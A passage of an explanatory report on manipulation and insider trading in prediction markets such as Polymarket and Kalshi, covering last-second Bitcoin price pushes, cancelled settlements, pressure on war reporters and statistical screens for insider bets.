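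The argument from almost-settled bets is weaker for a share at 90 cents than for one at 99 cents. If Bitcoin's remaining movement follows a bell curve, a share at 90 cents is 44% as sensitive to Bitcoin's price as a share at 50 cents, compared with 7% for a share at 99 cents. The timing is harder to explain as hedging, unless market makers do all their hedging in the final seconds.

These findings are consistent with the older evidence that prices recover from manipulation, since Bitcoin's price recovered quickly. In Hanson and Oprea's model, a manipulator loses money to better-informed traders, but here the contract repays the manipulator before those traders can respond.

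### More time, or an average

Dai and colleagues' model shows why a longer contract is harder to manipulate. Each Bitcoin trade before the close moves the price one step up or down. A share π of the traders know whether Bitcoin is really worth more or less than its starting price and trade accordingly, while the rest buy or sell at random. A final push decides the result only if the earlier buys and sells have nearly canceled out. After an even number of trades *n*, the chance that they balance exactly is

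C(*n*, *n*/2) × ((1 − π²)/4)^(*n*/2),

where C(*n*, *n*/2) is the number of ways to arrange equal numbers of buys and sells. If one trader in five is informed, this chance is 48% after two trades, 12% after 20 and 1% after 100.

Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract fits the prediction. Order flow rose by only about 7% in the last ten seconds before it settled, with no detectable reversal. However, that estimate covers October 2025 to February 2026, before the five-minute contract launched, when traders may not yet have learned to influence the settlement price.

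The other remedy is to settle on an average price. Polymarket switched the five-minute contract to a 30-second average on August 7, 2026, and to a 60-second average on August 14. A trader who pushes Bitcoin up by $60 for the last ten seconds raises a 60-second average by only $10. The table shows how often the less likely side won under each rule.

| Price of the favorite | Single reading, burst against favorite | Single reading, normal period | 60-second average, burst against favorite | 60-second average, normal period |
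|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 cents | 65.4% | 41.4% | 23.5% | 46.3% |
| 60–70 cents | 68.3% | 29.1% | 16.0% | 32.9% |
| 70–80 cents | 54.3% | 17.7% | 22.5% | 24.4% |
| 80–90 cents | 54.4% | 8.7% | 12.0% | 13.2% |
| 90 cents or more | 34.2% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% |

The single-reading figures cover February 12 to April 8, and the averaged figures cover August 14 to October 31. Dai and colleagues took the favorite's price ten seconds before the close under the old rule and 60 seconds before it under the new one.

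Averaging weakens every late price move, including those that follow real news, so the table alone cannot show that the earlier bursts were deliberate. The change in traders' behavior is better evidence. In the 79 days before the switch, the late jump in order flow was still about 3.3 times as large in close contests as in other periods, but that difference disappeared after the switch. The researchers also found little sign that manipulators were spreading their trades over the whole minute instead.

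The profits almost disappeared too. Dai and colleagues applied their test again to the 79 days before the switch and found 921 wallets that had made $7.4 million in manipulated periods. Over the next 79 days, under the 60-second rule, the same wallets made $8,000 in such periods. Part of the fall was probably inevitable, because some of the 921 had been lucky and were unlikely to stay so. Bloomberg had also reported the study in July, which may have scared some traders away. Ordinary trading probably explains many of the earlier bursts, since bursts above the original threshold still occurred in 6.2% of periods after the switch, compared with 10.3% before. But the change in close contests is hard to explain unless at least some traders had been pushing the price on purpose.

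It is unclear how many of the 921 wallets were run by AI agents. On average, each wallet traded in about 20 five-minute periods a day, a pace that a person, a bot or an agent could keep up.

### Losing a bet without paying

Some traders escaped their losses without changing the event or the data. In *The Ghosts of Polymarket*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that people were exploiting the short gap between Polymarket matching a trade and the trade settling on the blockchain. A trader could make a bet, see that it was losing, and cause the settlement to fail. Winning bets settled as usual, so the trader had a chance of profit with little risk of loss.

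Shen and colleagues examined 2,037,304 failed settlements between August 2025 and August 2026 and attributed 994,196 of them to deliberate cancellation. If those trades had settled, the people who canceled them would have lost a net $103.7 million. In the worst hour, on May 4, almost a quarter of settlement transactions failed. Polymarket has introduced fixes, but the problem persisted when the researchers wrote their paper.

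The gap is most valuable in very short contracts, where a few seconds can decide the bet. A few seconds rarely matter in a war contract, although they may when news of a strike breaks. Shen and colleagues list AI agents, people and bots among those who might treat a reported trade as complete. An agent that bought shares and immediately sold a related contract to reduce its risk could find that only the sale had settled. This is an inference from the design, since the failed settlements do not show how many agents lost money this way.

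### Pressure on the people who report a war

On March 10, 2026, an Iranian missile landed in open ground near the Israeli city of Beit Shemesh. Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, reported the impact. People had wagered more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and under the rules, missiles that Israel intercepted did not count. If Fabian had written that only fragments of an intercepted missile fell, he would have helped people who bet on No.

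Fabian (2026), in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill*, describes what followed. Strangers asked him, at first politely, to correct the item. Someone circulated a fake email in which he appeared to agree. A journalist at another outlet passed on an acquaintance's request that he change it. The acquaintance later admitted to betting on Polymarket and offered the journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian. Another man sent threats that mentioned Fabian's parents and siblings, and wrote that Fabian was about to cost his group $900,000. Fabian went to the police and left the report as it was. Polymarket condemned the threats, said it had banned the accounts involved and promised to give their details to the authorities.

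The pressure frightened Fabian enough that he considered revising the report, according to an interview described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He worries that a share of the winnings might persuade other journalists to change theirs.

A change to a war map coincided with a payout on Polymarket. The contract, on whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad by November 15, 2025, depended on a map published by the Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington. Under the rules in Struct's *Will Russia capture Myrnohrad by November 15*, Yes would win if any part of one road intersection turned red on the map by the deadline, even if Russia didn't hold the intersection afterward. 404 Media's *Unauthorized Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that a false Russian advance appeared on the map around the time the bet resolved, and then vanished.

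The Institute for the Study of War acknowledged an unauthorized edit made on the night of November 15 and apologized. Its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) does not mention betting. Responsible Statecraft reports that a member of the institute's staff apparently made the edit. The timing is suspicious, but it does not prove that the editor held shares or was helping someone who did.

Organizations that track a war may not want their work used to settle bets. DeepState, a Ukrainian mapping project, objected to Polymarket's use of its battlefield data, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian war tracking project DeepState accuses crypto prediction platform Polymarket* (2025). Around the same time, a bettor accused the Institute for the Study of War of falsifying its maps. Mapmakers whose work settles bets can face accusations of fraud from bettors who lose.

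Traders could tamper with measuring instruments as well as influence people. Polymarket's contracts on the temperature in Paris, though hardly about a sensitive event, relied on a weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport that recorded sudden evening spikes on April 6 and 15, 2026. DL News reports that a handful of new Polymarket accounts won large bets on those days. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that total betting on each day was more than double the usual amount for April. Météo-France, the national weather agency, inspected the station and filed a complaint of tampering, citing physical findings on one instrument as well as the sensor data. These findings are stronger evidence than unusual temperatures and winning bets alone, but police were still investigating in April.

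### When token holders decide

When a dispute on Polymarket goes to a vote, UMA token holders may have to decide a question as fine as whether a missile counts as intercepted, and some of them may also hold shares in the contract. The penalty for siding with the minority can discourage honest voting, because small voters who expect a few large holders to choose the wrong answer are safest choosing it too.

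The 65% threshold also lets anyone with more than 35% of the staked tokens block a result, at least for that round. The cost of influencing a vote depends on the price of the tokens and the size of the penalty, while the reward depends on how much people have bet. The procedure does not raise this cost when a war market becomes unusually large.

The rarity of votes is only partly reassuring, because the site is dominated by contracts on sports scores and cryptocurrency prices, which rarely leave room for dispute. Contracts on captured towns and intercepted missiles probably produce more than their share of disputes.

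### From Bitcoin to war markets

The Myrnohrad contract and the five-minute Bitcoin contract shared a weakness, because a single reading at a known time settled each one and a later correction could not change the result. A war contract could instead require the Institute for the Study of War's map to show a town as captured on several consecutive days. The institute has since begun to mark when its daily map is final, so a market could ignore edits still in progress.

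Kalshi's contract on Ali Khamenei settled at the last price before his death. Under such a rule, the contract's own price decides the payout, so traders could manipulate the settlement by pushing the price. Settling at an average price over several hours would make this harder. These points are inferred from the rule, not from evidence of what traders did.

A single disputed fact, such as whether a missile was intercepted, can't be averaged. Using several independent sources would help, but if a dozen news sites repeat one correspondent's report, bettors still have only one person to threaten.

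Extra time also carries a risk in war markets that it doesn't carry in Bitcoin markets. A longer Bitcoin contract lets more trades move the price away from the threshold before anyone can push it. In a dispute over a missile, the event is already over, and a longer wait gives bettors more time to pressure witnesses. They were still threatening Fabian six days after the missile landed.

Manipulation is also much harder to detect in war markets. Dai and colleagues could identify a burst of trading as abnormal because they had some 16,000 periods to compare and could see the price fall back seconds later. Each battle happens only once, so investigators have no comparable periods. A changed map or a rewritten news report might look like an ordinary correction, and they would need messages, access records or a witness to show otherwise.

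## How much insider trading has there been?

A trader who already knows that a strike is coming can profit just by buying Yes shares, without pushing the price or threatening a reporter. Only a few people face public accusations of trading on secrets this way, but statistical studies of Polymarket have flagged from about 2,000 accounts to more than 210,000 bets as suspicious. The numbers differ partly because the studies count different things and partly because trading records show how much people won but not what they knew beforehand.

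### The people accused

Israel brought criminal charges before the United States did. In February 2026, Israeli authorities indicted a civilian and a military reservist who had allegedly used classified wartime information to profit on Polymarket. Mitts and Ofir's *From Iran to Taylor Swift* lists the indictments among several episodes of suspiciously well-timed trading.

The first US criminal case concerns the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro on January 3, 2026. Prosecutors say that Gannon Van Dyke, a US Army Special Forces master sergeant, helped plan and carry out the raid. The indictment, as summarized in Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026), alleges that he signed a nondisclosure agreement covering the mission on December 8, opened a Polymarket account on December 26 and spent $33,934 on contracts predicting Maduro's removal and US operations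 in Venezuela. Nechepurenko's *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) puts the alleged profit at about $409,881 from 13 trades. If Van Dyke held every share until it paid $1, he bought them for less than eight cents each on average.

Prosecutors charged Van Dyke in April, and the CFTC filed a civil case against him. He has pleaded not guilty. His lawyers do not concede that he made the trades, and they argue that public information could have prompted them. The judge refused to dismiss the charges, and jury selection began on December 7, 2026, so no court has yet decided whether he broke the law.

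Gabriel Perez, a White House teleprompter operator, agreed to a $172,000 settlement, so the evidence was not tested at trial. Teleprompter operators can see speeches early, and prediction markets sell contracts on whether a politician will say a particular word. Such contracts made up 36% of Polymarket's political markets up to March 2026 but only 1% of the money bet on those markets, according to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026).

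Employees of private companies know valuable secrets too. Michele Spagnuolo, a Google employee, has been accused of insider trading. An employee of the accounting firm KPMG reportedly faces charges over Polymarket bets on companies the firm audits (Tupikova, 2026, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*). An auditor may see a company's results before investors do, and Polymarket lists contracts on whether companies will beat earnings forecasts. Mitts and Ofir note smaller cases, in which a video editor for the YouTube creator MrBeast and a political candidate received modest fines.

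Other traders are under suspicion but have not been publicly charged. Tupikova's *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* (2026) reports that Polymarket has referred dozens of its users to the US Justice Department. In October 2026, Kalshi was examining a handful of small bets that had correctly predicted the next White House press secretary, according to KGTV's *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump's next press secretary* (2026).

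Some of the most remarkable bets came just before the strike on Iran on February 28, 2026. Mitts and Ofir found six newly created wallets that together made about $1.2 million by buying Yes shares for as little as 10 cents. One of them, "Magamyman," placed its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance of a strike, and made about $553,000. People found these wallets by looking for suspicious winners after the strike, so the profits are less surprising than they would be for six wallets picked at random. A popular contract will always have some buyers who got in shortly before the news.

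### Five signals and 210,000 bets

To see whether such episodes were part of a pattern, Mitts and Ofir examined more than 93,000 Polymarket markets and nearly 50,000 wallets from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each wallet separately in each market it traded, since someone may know a secret about one event and nothing special about the next. The score combines five signals:

- how large the bet was compared with other traders' bets
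- how large it was compared with the same trader's other bets
- how much profit it made
- how soon before the event the trader placed it
- how consistently the trader backed one side

Mitts and Ofir flagged 210,718 pairs of a wallet and a market, or "bets" for short. Of these bets, 69.9% won, and Mitts and Ofir estimate that they made $143 million in total abnormal profit. They used a permutation test, which reshuffles the data many times, to estimate the win rate expected by chance. The actual win rate was more than 60 standard deviations above the chance average.

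That result is less conclusive than it sounds, because profit is one of the five signals. Selecting bets partly because they made money raises the win rate even if the traders had no inside information. The permutation test corrects for this only if the reshuffled bets go through the same selection as the real ones.

The totals also suggest that many of the flagged traders had no inside information. Flagged bets averaged more than four per wallet in the study, and few people have inside knowledge of four separate events (although one secret can justify bets on several related contracts). The average profit was only about $680 per flagged bet, and about 63,000 of them lost. An insider can lose if a plan changes at the last minute, but someone who knows that a strike has been ordered should seldom lose.

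Mitts and Ofir call $143 million a lower bound because they counted only purchases, left out positions below $500 and could not detect insiders who kept their bets small. These are good reasons to think they missed some informed trading. But their total also includes profits from lucky bets and lawful research, so insiders could have made more or less than that. Mitts and Ofir acknowledge that some of the patterns may be coincidences, and that a winning bet may be half of a hedge whose other half lost money.

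### The problem with election bets

Mitts and Ofir's screen also flagged bets on elections, whose results nobody can know beforehand. Suppose a bettor pays for a private poll before the 2024 presidential election, finds that Donald Trump is doing better than the odds imply, and puts $500,000 on him in the last week. The bet is unusually large, one-sided, close to the event and profitable, so it would score highly on all five signals, even though the bettor only did careful research.

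Someone without inside information might place the same bet as an insider on a hunch. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a research group, points out that bets on unlikely outcomes won more often than expected in the 2024 election because the markets had underestimated Trump. Bettors could have won those bets without secret information or special skill.

A high score is therefore at most evidence of informed trading. To prove insider trading, investigators would also have to show that the trader had non-public information and a duty not to use it. Mitts and Ofir describe a user called "romanticpaul" who bought heavily into contracts on Taylor Swift's engagement in the days before she announced it. Even if the buyer had heard the news from a friend of the couple, trading on it might not have broken any duty.

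### Separating skill from luck

The finance researcher Roberto Gómez-Cram and three co-authors tried to measure luck directly. Their working paper covers about 1.72 million accounts and $13.76 billion in Polymarket trading from 2023 to 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post. Nechepurenko describes their test in detail:

1. Take everything an account did, including which events it traded, how much, at what prices and when.
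2. For each event, randomly choose whether the account bought or sold, and leave everything else unchanged.
3. Calculate what the account would have earned, and repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Call the account skilled if its real profit falls in the top 5% of the simulated ones.

About 3% of accounts (54,477) passed. To check that they weren't just lucky, the researchers classified accounts using some of the events and tested them again on the rest. Of the accounts that looked skilled the first time, 44% did so again, compared with about 10% in published studies of mutual fund managers. Many of these accounts probably have a real advantage, but it could come from reading basketball injury reports quickly or from a good weather model as easily as from a classified briefing.

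The test also can't detect the most familiar kind of suspect, someone who opens an account, makes one bet on a secret operation and leaves. If an account traded on only one event and won, half of the random versions make the same winning choice, so its profit can't fall in the top 5%. The account would have to win on five separate events to pass that threshold, since the chance of doing as well at random would then be 1 in 32, or about 3%. The test therefore classified three accounts that made large, well-timed bets on Maduro's capture as lucky rather than skilled.

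Gómez-Cram and his co-authors used a different rule for these one-time traders. It flags accounts created within seven days before an event, used only for that event, and never used again after the contracts resolved. Each account must also have traded at least $1,000 and made at least $1,000 in profit. The rule flagged 1,950 accounts, with an average profit of about $15,013 and a median of $2,758.

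According to Nechepurenko, the researchers' profit figure for one of the three Maduro accounts matches the sum in Van Dyke's indictment to the dollar. The rule can therefore pick out an account whose trading prosecutors consider criminal, but this is not an independent test, because the researchers used the Maduro bets to motivate the rule before applying it to other events. They also found that the flagged accounts' trades predicted how contracts would resolve. Much of that was inevitable, since an account had to make at least $1,000 to be flagged, and it would usually have had to back the winning side to do so.

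Many innocent people could meet the same conditions. Nechepurenko suggests newcomers who make one bet during a famous event, traders who use a fresh account each time for privacy, and people who open accounts to collect promotional rewards. A bot run for a single event and then switched off would also meet them. Nobody has published a check of the 1,950 accounts against a list of known insiders, so the share that the rule flagged by mistake is unknown.

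### How luck fills a list of suspects

That share could be large. Suppose that over several years 10,000 people each open a Polymarket account, put $1,000 on one contract at 10 cents a share, and never trade again. None of them has inside information, and the prices are accurate, so about 1,000 win. Each winner makes a $9,000 profit and satisfies every condition of the rule.

If 50 insiders also place the same bet and all win, the rule flags 1,050 accounts. A winner in this example has about a 95% chance of being innocent, even though each innocent bettor had only a 10% chance of winning.

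The rule works much better when insiders make up a larger share of traders. Suppose all 50 insiders, but only 200 of the innocent newcomers, bet on secret military operations. About 20 of the 200 win by luck, so the rule flags about 70 accounts, and 71% of them belong to insiders. The same trading pattern is much stronger evidence of insider trading in a market on a secret raid than in one on a football match.

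A stricter profit requirement would not necessarily help. If it were $5,000 instead of $1,000, every lucky winner in the example would still meet it, but an insider who made a $3,000 profit by betting $1,000 at 25 cents a share would not.

### Long shots on war

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective compared markets where insiders are plausible with markets where they are not. It searched all 435,672 markets that Polymarket settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026 for large bets on outcomes that seemed unlikely. It counted a bet as a long shot if one wallet spent at least $2,500 within an hour at an average price of 35 cents or less. Of the 66,425 long shots it found, 14% won.

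Long shots won 51.8% of the time in markets on military and defense matters, compared with 23.5% for elections and 23.6% for contracts on politicians' speeches. Since long shots cost at most 35 cents a share, no more than about 35% of them should win if prices are accurate. The military win rate is far above that limit, so those long shots were priced too low when people bet on them.

Insider trading is only one possible explanation for the result. Long shots on the same event win or lose together. When the United States struck Iranian nuclear sites on June 21, 2025, that one operation decided contracts for Saturday, Sunday and Monday, and 19 long shots on them won. The period also included the raid on Venezuela and the 2026 strike on Iran. If most traders underestimated how willing the US government was to use force, long shots on military action would have won unusually often without any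 leaks, just as long shots on Trump did in 2024.

The Collective partly addressed this by looking at individual wallets. If traders had only misjudged the odds, the wins should have been spread widely among people who bet on the unlikely side. In markets on elections and approval ratings, 11% of wallets won at least 90% of their long shots, compared with 18% in markets where a government body or another small group decided the outcome. If the 11% roughly measures luck, luck would not explain the other seven percentage points, or about two in five of the very successful wallets in the second group. This estimate is better than treating every winner as a suspect, but it assumes luck works the same way in both kinds of market. The comparison also depends on how often people bet, because a wallet with only one long shot can have a perfect record.

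The timing of the bets adds to the suspicion. In military markets, winning long shots outnumbered losing ones in five of the last six two-hour periods before the market closed. However, the Collective counted these periods back from the moment of resolution. A contract on a strike usually closes early if the strike happens, and any long shot on Yes placed in the few hours before that early close wins, even if the buyer had no inside information. Some buyers may also have been reacting to the first public reports before Polymarket settled the contract.

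The June 2025 case avoids the second problem, because the Collective removed all trades made after the strike. The long shots were still concentrated in the hours before the strike. Eight wallets bet $164,292 on them and made $1.8 million. Four of these wallets bought almost only winning shares and sold almost none of them early. Most traders who see a share rise from 10 to 90 cents are tempted to take the profit. The US military had sent decoy bombers in another direction, so the exact timing would have been hard to work out from public information. These bets are among the strongest statistical evidence of leaks, but they don't show who placed them.

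Wallets with well-timed bets may also belong to people who copy insiders. Anyone can watch trades on the blockchain, and the Collective reports that some AI bots look for signs of insider trading and alert their users so they can bet on the same side. If one soldier buys and 20 followers copy the trade, researchers may flag 21 wallets even though only the soldier had inside information.

### How much of the move came before the news?

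Nechepurenko took a different approach and measured leaks in a market's price without trying to identify the traders. Nechepurenko (2026), in *ForesightFlow*, defines an Information Leakage Score as

(price just before the news − opening price) ÷ (final price − opening price).

If a contract opens at $0.20, trades at $0.44 when the first news report appears and pays out $1, the score is 0.24 ÷ 0.80, or 0.30. This means 30% of the total price move came before the news.

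The score works poorly for the contracts that attract the most suspicion. Nechepurenko collected eight publicly documented episodes of suspected insider trading, covering 32 Polymarket markets, and found that 87.5% of the cases involved contracts with a deadline, such as whether the United States would strike Iran by February 28. The price of Yes on such a contract normally falls as the deadline approaches and nothing happens. Suppose it opens at $0.20 and falls to $0.10, and insiders then push it up to $0.15 just before a strike. The score is −0.05 ÷ 0.80, or about −0.06, even though information leaked.

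Insiders have good reason to choose contracts with deadlines. Even when the public knows that an attack is likely, only a few people know the day. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective looked at 56 Polymarket contracts on Israeli attacks in Yemen in September 2025. Yes shares cost 10 cents on average when the contract specified a single day, and 43 cents when it covered more than a week. A winning $1,000 bet would make $9,000 at the lower price and about $1,300 at the higher one. However, Nechepurenko's list comes from public reports, and journalists cover wars closely. Contracts about wars usually have deadlines, so the 87.5% figure doesn't measure how strongly insiders in general prefer such contracts.

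A version of the score adjusted for contracts with deadlines has not worked well on a large scale. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026) started with 12,708 markets on military, corporate and regulatory events but could calculate the adjusted score for only 88. Only 12 of those scores stayed reasonably stable after small changes to the assumed time the news broke. Of the 32 markets on the list of suspected insider trading, only one, on the approval of a Bitcoin fund, received a score, and it was close to zero.

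Insider trading is hard to measure partly because someone has to decide when the news became public. Nechepurenko used a language model to search for the date of each event, but a second, independent search gave the same date only 57.8% of the time. For a $269 million contract on US forces entering Iran by April 30, 2026, the score was 0.11 when measured up to the first news of the operation and −0.33 when measured up to an hour before the contract resolved. A regulator could easily draw opposite conclusions depending on which end point was used.

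### How common is it?

Some people have almost certainly traded on secrets in prediction markets, and this has probably happened repeatedly in military markets. No one knows how often it happens across all prediction markets, and none of the published totals is a reliable estimate.

The 1,950 accounts that Gómez-Cram and his co-authors flagged are about one in 880 of the accounts they studied, with combined profits of roughly $29 million. Mitts and Ofir's $143 million is about half of 1% of the $28.6 billion in Polymarket trading that Qin and Yang counted after removing duplicates, though the $143 million covers a longer period. Suspicious profits are therefore small compared with total trading. They could still account for much of the money people win on a particular raid or strike, because those markets are small and a few insiders can buy a large share of the cheap contracts.

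A careful insider could also escape all four detection methods by using an old account, splitting the money among several wallets, placing small losing bets as cover, or selling before the outcome is known. The methods all rely on Polymarket's public records, so outsiders can't repeat them on Kalshi, where the number of people caught depends on how hard the company looks.

The most useful missing evidence is a set of flagged accounts whose owners investigators have identified and questioned. Researchers could work out what proportion were insiders and apply it to similar accounts. Van Dyke's alleged account is only one example, and estimates of its profit differ. Mitts and Ofir put it at roughly $485,000 on a $38,500 investment, compared with $409,881 on $33,934 in the criminal case. The dozens of traders whom Polymarket referred to the Justice Department could eventually provide a better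 sample, although Polymarket presumably chose them because they looked suspicious.

Nobody has shown that an AI agent took part in any of the documented cases. The named defendants are people, and the allegations concern secrets that people learned through their work. The owners of most flagged wallets are unknown, so some could be run by bots or agents. The clearest role for AI in this evidence is in the bots that alert users to suspected insider trading. These bots react to trades that appear to be based on secret information, and they don't need access to that information.

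## Does insider trading make prices better or do harm?

When an officer who knows about a coming strike buys Yes shares, the price rises toward the $1 each share will be worth once the strike happens. Unlike manipulators, insiders usually make prices more accurate, so some economists want prediction markets to let insiders trade. Critics reply that insiders take money from other traders, reveal secrets, betray the people who trusted them and sometimes change their own decisions to win a bet. The evidence on both sides comes from human traders and from accounts whose owners are unknown, so any conclusions about AI agents are inferences.

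### The case for letting insiders trade

Robin Hanson, the economist who argued that manipulators can improve prices, defends insiders more openly than anyone who runs an exchange. "You want them trading," he says in *Kalshi and Polymarket are racing to ban insider trading* (Roytburg, 2026). He argues that people consult these markets to make better decisions, that insiders know the most, and that the chance of a profit gets them to reveal what they know. According to *Prediction markets have an inescapable insider trading problem*, he said in 2024 that accurate prices are the priority even if insiders discourage other people from betting.

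In the hours before the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize was announced, the price of a contract on the winner rose from below 2 cents to well above 70. The Norwegian Nobel Institute began looking for a leak, but the law professors Macey and Enriques (2026), in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, regard the price rise as the market working as it should. They argue that a share of stock helps a company raise money even when its price is a little wrong, whereas a prediction market produces nothing of value except its prices.

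People who run the platforms tend to praise the information prediction markets produce without defending insider trading. Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's founder, told CBS News that its contracts give people a reason to "dig into what's going on in Venezuela" and get an edge, which is an argument for research. Vlad Tenev, the chief executive of Kalshi's partner Robinhood, said that prediction markets can deliver news before it happens. Insiders are often the only people who could supply such news, yet both Kalshi and Polymarket forbid insider trading. When asked about the suspicious bet on Nicolás Maduro's removal, Coplan called it "more of a fluke," according to Berkman Klein Center's *Dozens of Polymarket Bets Show Signs of Insider Trading, The Times Finds* (2026).

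That bet also shows a weakness in Hanson's argument. An insider wants to buy cheaply, so they have a reason to keep the price from rising until they finish buying. The Maduro trader paid only a few cents a share, and Macey and Enriques conclude that the purchases apparently had little effect on the price. Anyone who checked the odds that evening would still have thought the raid very unlikely.

Insiders also seem to contribute little to accuracy overall. Macey and Enriques rely on research by Roberto Gómez-Cram and his co-authors, who credit most of Polymarket's accuracy to the roughly 3% of accounts they classify as skilled. These accounts traded in 78 markets on average, far more than anyone could have inside information about. The same researchers counted 967 likely insiders, using a different screen from the one that flagged 1,950 accounts. These insiders accounted for 0.2% of trading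 volume and were active in only 6% of markets. A ban that worked perfectly would therefore reduce accuracy only slightly in most markets. The loss would be largest in markets on closely held secrets, where research cannot replace what insiders know.

### What insiders cost other traders

Suppose a market maker thinks a contract has a 50% chance of paying $1. It offers to buy Yes shares at 48 cents and sell them at 52. Over many such contracts, 100 customers each buy a share. Eighty have no special knowledge, and their shares are worth 50 cents on average, so the market maker earns 2 cents from each, or $1.60 in total. The other 20 are insiders who buy only when they know the answer is Yes. The market maker loses 48 cents to each of them, or $9.60 in total, which leaves it with a net loss of $8.

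To break even, the market maker must raise its selling price to 60 cents. It then earns 10 cents from each of the 80 ordinary customers and loses 40 cents to each of the 20 insiders, so it gains $8 and loses $8. If insiders are equally common among people who buy No, it must also cut its buying price to 40 cents. The gap between the two prices grows from 4 cents to 20, and ordinary customers pay for it. In general, the selling price must exceed the fair price *P* (in cents) by α × (100 − *P*), where α is the share of buyers who are insiders.

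*Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) tested this reasoning on 41.6 million Kalshi trades. It compared about 15,500 markets on a single person or company with about 463,000 on subjects such as inflation, stock indexes and Bitcoin, where nobody is likely to know the answer in advance. A given amount of one-sided trading moved prices further in the markets on a single person or company, and almost none of that movement later reversed. Both findings suggest that the trades carried real information.

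But the gap between buying and selling prices was only slightly wider in single-name markets. When Bartlett and O'Hara used quotes no more than five minutes old, customers in these markets paid about 0.7 cents more per share to trade immediately, or 1.2 cents more when busier markets were given more weight. The difference faded when they used older quotes. Across the whole sample, customers paid about 3 cents more than the midpoint between the two prices. At a price of 50 cents, that would cover a market maker's losses only if no more than 6% of buyers were informed.

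Yet traders who posted standing offers made more money in single-name markets, earning 1.91 cents per contract compared with 0.82 elsewhere. The people who accepted these offers paid too much for Yes. Single-name Yes shares priced between 40 and 49 cents paid out only 37% of the time, perhaps because people enjoy betting that a celebrity will turn up or an executive will say a certain word. These overpayments more than covered what the traders posting offers lost to informed traders.

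Before the 2026 Super Bowl, for example, Jeff Bezos's stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, and fraternity members bet that Bezos would not attend. The price of Yes fell from roughly 70 cents to 30 cents. The market makers still finished $29,274 ahead, because other people bought 518,000 Yes contracts that paid nothing. But market makers lost $75,754 over the life of a contract on whether Netflix would say "Warner Bros" on an earnings call. A co-chief executive said "Warner Brothers," and some traders realized that this did not satisfy the rules. Those traders relied only on the public call and the contract's rules, so a ban on insider trading would not have prevented the loss.

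Bartlett and O'Hara measured all informed trading, and they assumed that market makers hold their shares until the contract settles. Their main comparison also leaves out politics and war. If people who bet on a secret raid are less likely to overpay for Yes shares than bettors in other markets, market makers may have to widen their spreads or stop trading in markets on such raids.

So insiders cost other traders money, even where the gap between prices stays narrow. Mitts and Ofir call the result regressive, because money passes from ordinary bettors to people with privileged access. Hanson replies that uninformed traders should leave, just as a poker player who can't spot the fool should leave the table. But if they all left, insiders would have nobody to win money from and no reason to reveal what they know. Crooked Timber's *Even breaks* (2005) made a related point, that a commercial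 exchange has its own reasons to keep insiders out, since few customers will bet against someone who can't lose.

Macey and Enriques are less worried, because a bettor who quits loses only some entertainment. This underrates the problem, because by their own account ordinary bettors' losses pay for the research that makes prices accurate, and insiders compete for the same money. An analyst who expects to trade against an insider has less reason to buy satellite images.

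A sponsor can avoid this problem by funding the market. *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets* (Hanson, 2007) describes companies that run internal markets on sales or project deadlines and provide everyone's stakes. Employees with inside knowledge then win the company's money, so the company is paying for information it wants.

### When a trade gives away a secret

An insider's trade can also reveal information that the insider's own side wants to keep from others. In the 1960s, employees of the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur bought its shares after it found a huge ore deposit. Their purchases could have alerted landowners before the company had finished buying the surrounding land. Macey and Enriques think this problem hardly arises in prediction markets, except for contracts on company events, because the markets are meant to reveal information.

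Military contracts are a much more serious exception. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) describes an analysis by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective of wallets that typically were new, won a long-shot bet, and then disappeared. The analysis found 152 such wallets that had bet on military markets, with an average win rate of 97.2% and total winnings of $8 million. The group appears to have picked these wallets partly for their success, so the win rate is weak evidence of how many had inside information. The response of other traders is more revealing. Hours before the bombing of Iran began, one of the wallets bet on US military action, and two other traders copied it with bets of $200,000 and $100,000.

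If bettors can spot such a trade, so can an intelligence service. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given night is 2%. Large bets from new wallets appear before 80% of attacks but also on 5% of quiet nights. When such a bet appears, the chance of an attack that night rises to

(0.02 × 0.80) ÷ (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 25%.

Three out of four alarms would still be false, but a government might well move its leaders or put its air defenses on alert at those odds. The attacker could also place decoy bets to make the signal less reliable. We don't know whether Iran noticed the bets before the strike.

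When an officer bets on a planned operation, the benefit and the harm are hard to separate, because the more the trade improves the public forecast, the more clearly it warns the target. A warning may save civilians, which matters to the ethics of war markets but is not a reason for the officer's own government to allow the trade. Even a purchase that barely moves the price can give the operation away, because observers can see in Polymarket's records that a new wallet has made a large bet. Bots already copy suspicious trades, and an AI agent that watched wallets and searched the news could presumably spread a leak faster.

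To reduce insiders' advantage over other traders, Hanson suggested in 2007 that well-informed traders announce their trades in advance, perhaps by an hour, so that others could adjust their prices. This might work for an executive selling shares, but it would make leaks about sensitive events worse, because an officer who gave an hour's notice of a bet on a raid would reveal the raid.

Hanson's main reply is that secrets also leak through other channels. His blog post *Treat Info Institutions Alike* argues that anyone who wants to ban officials from trading, for fear they would reveal secrets, should also ban them from talking to reporters or gossiping. This is a fair challenge to a blanket ban on trading by government employees, but it doesn't justify letting a soldier bet on a secret raid, because soldiers aren't allowed to tell reporters about one either. A reporter can also hold a story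 until the troops are safe, whereas a trade on Polymarket is public at once. Hanson favors a middle course, in which organizations may use contracts to protect their secrets and journalists may try to uncover them.

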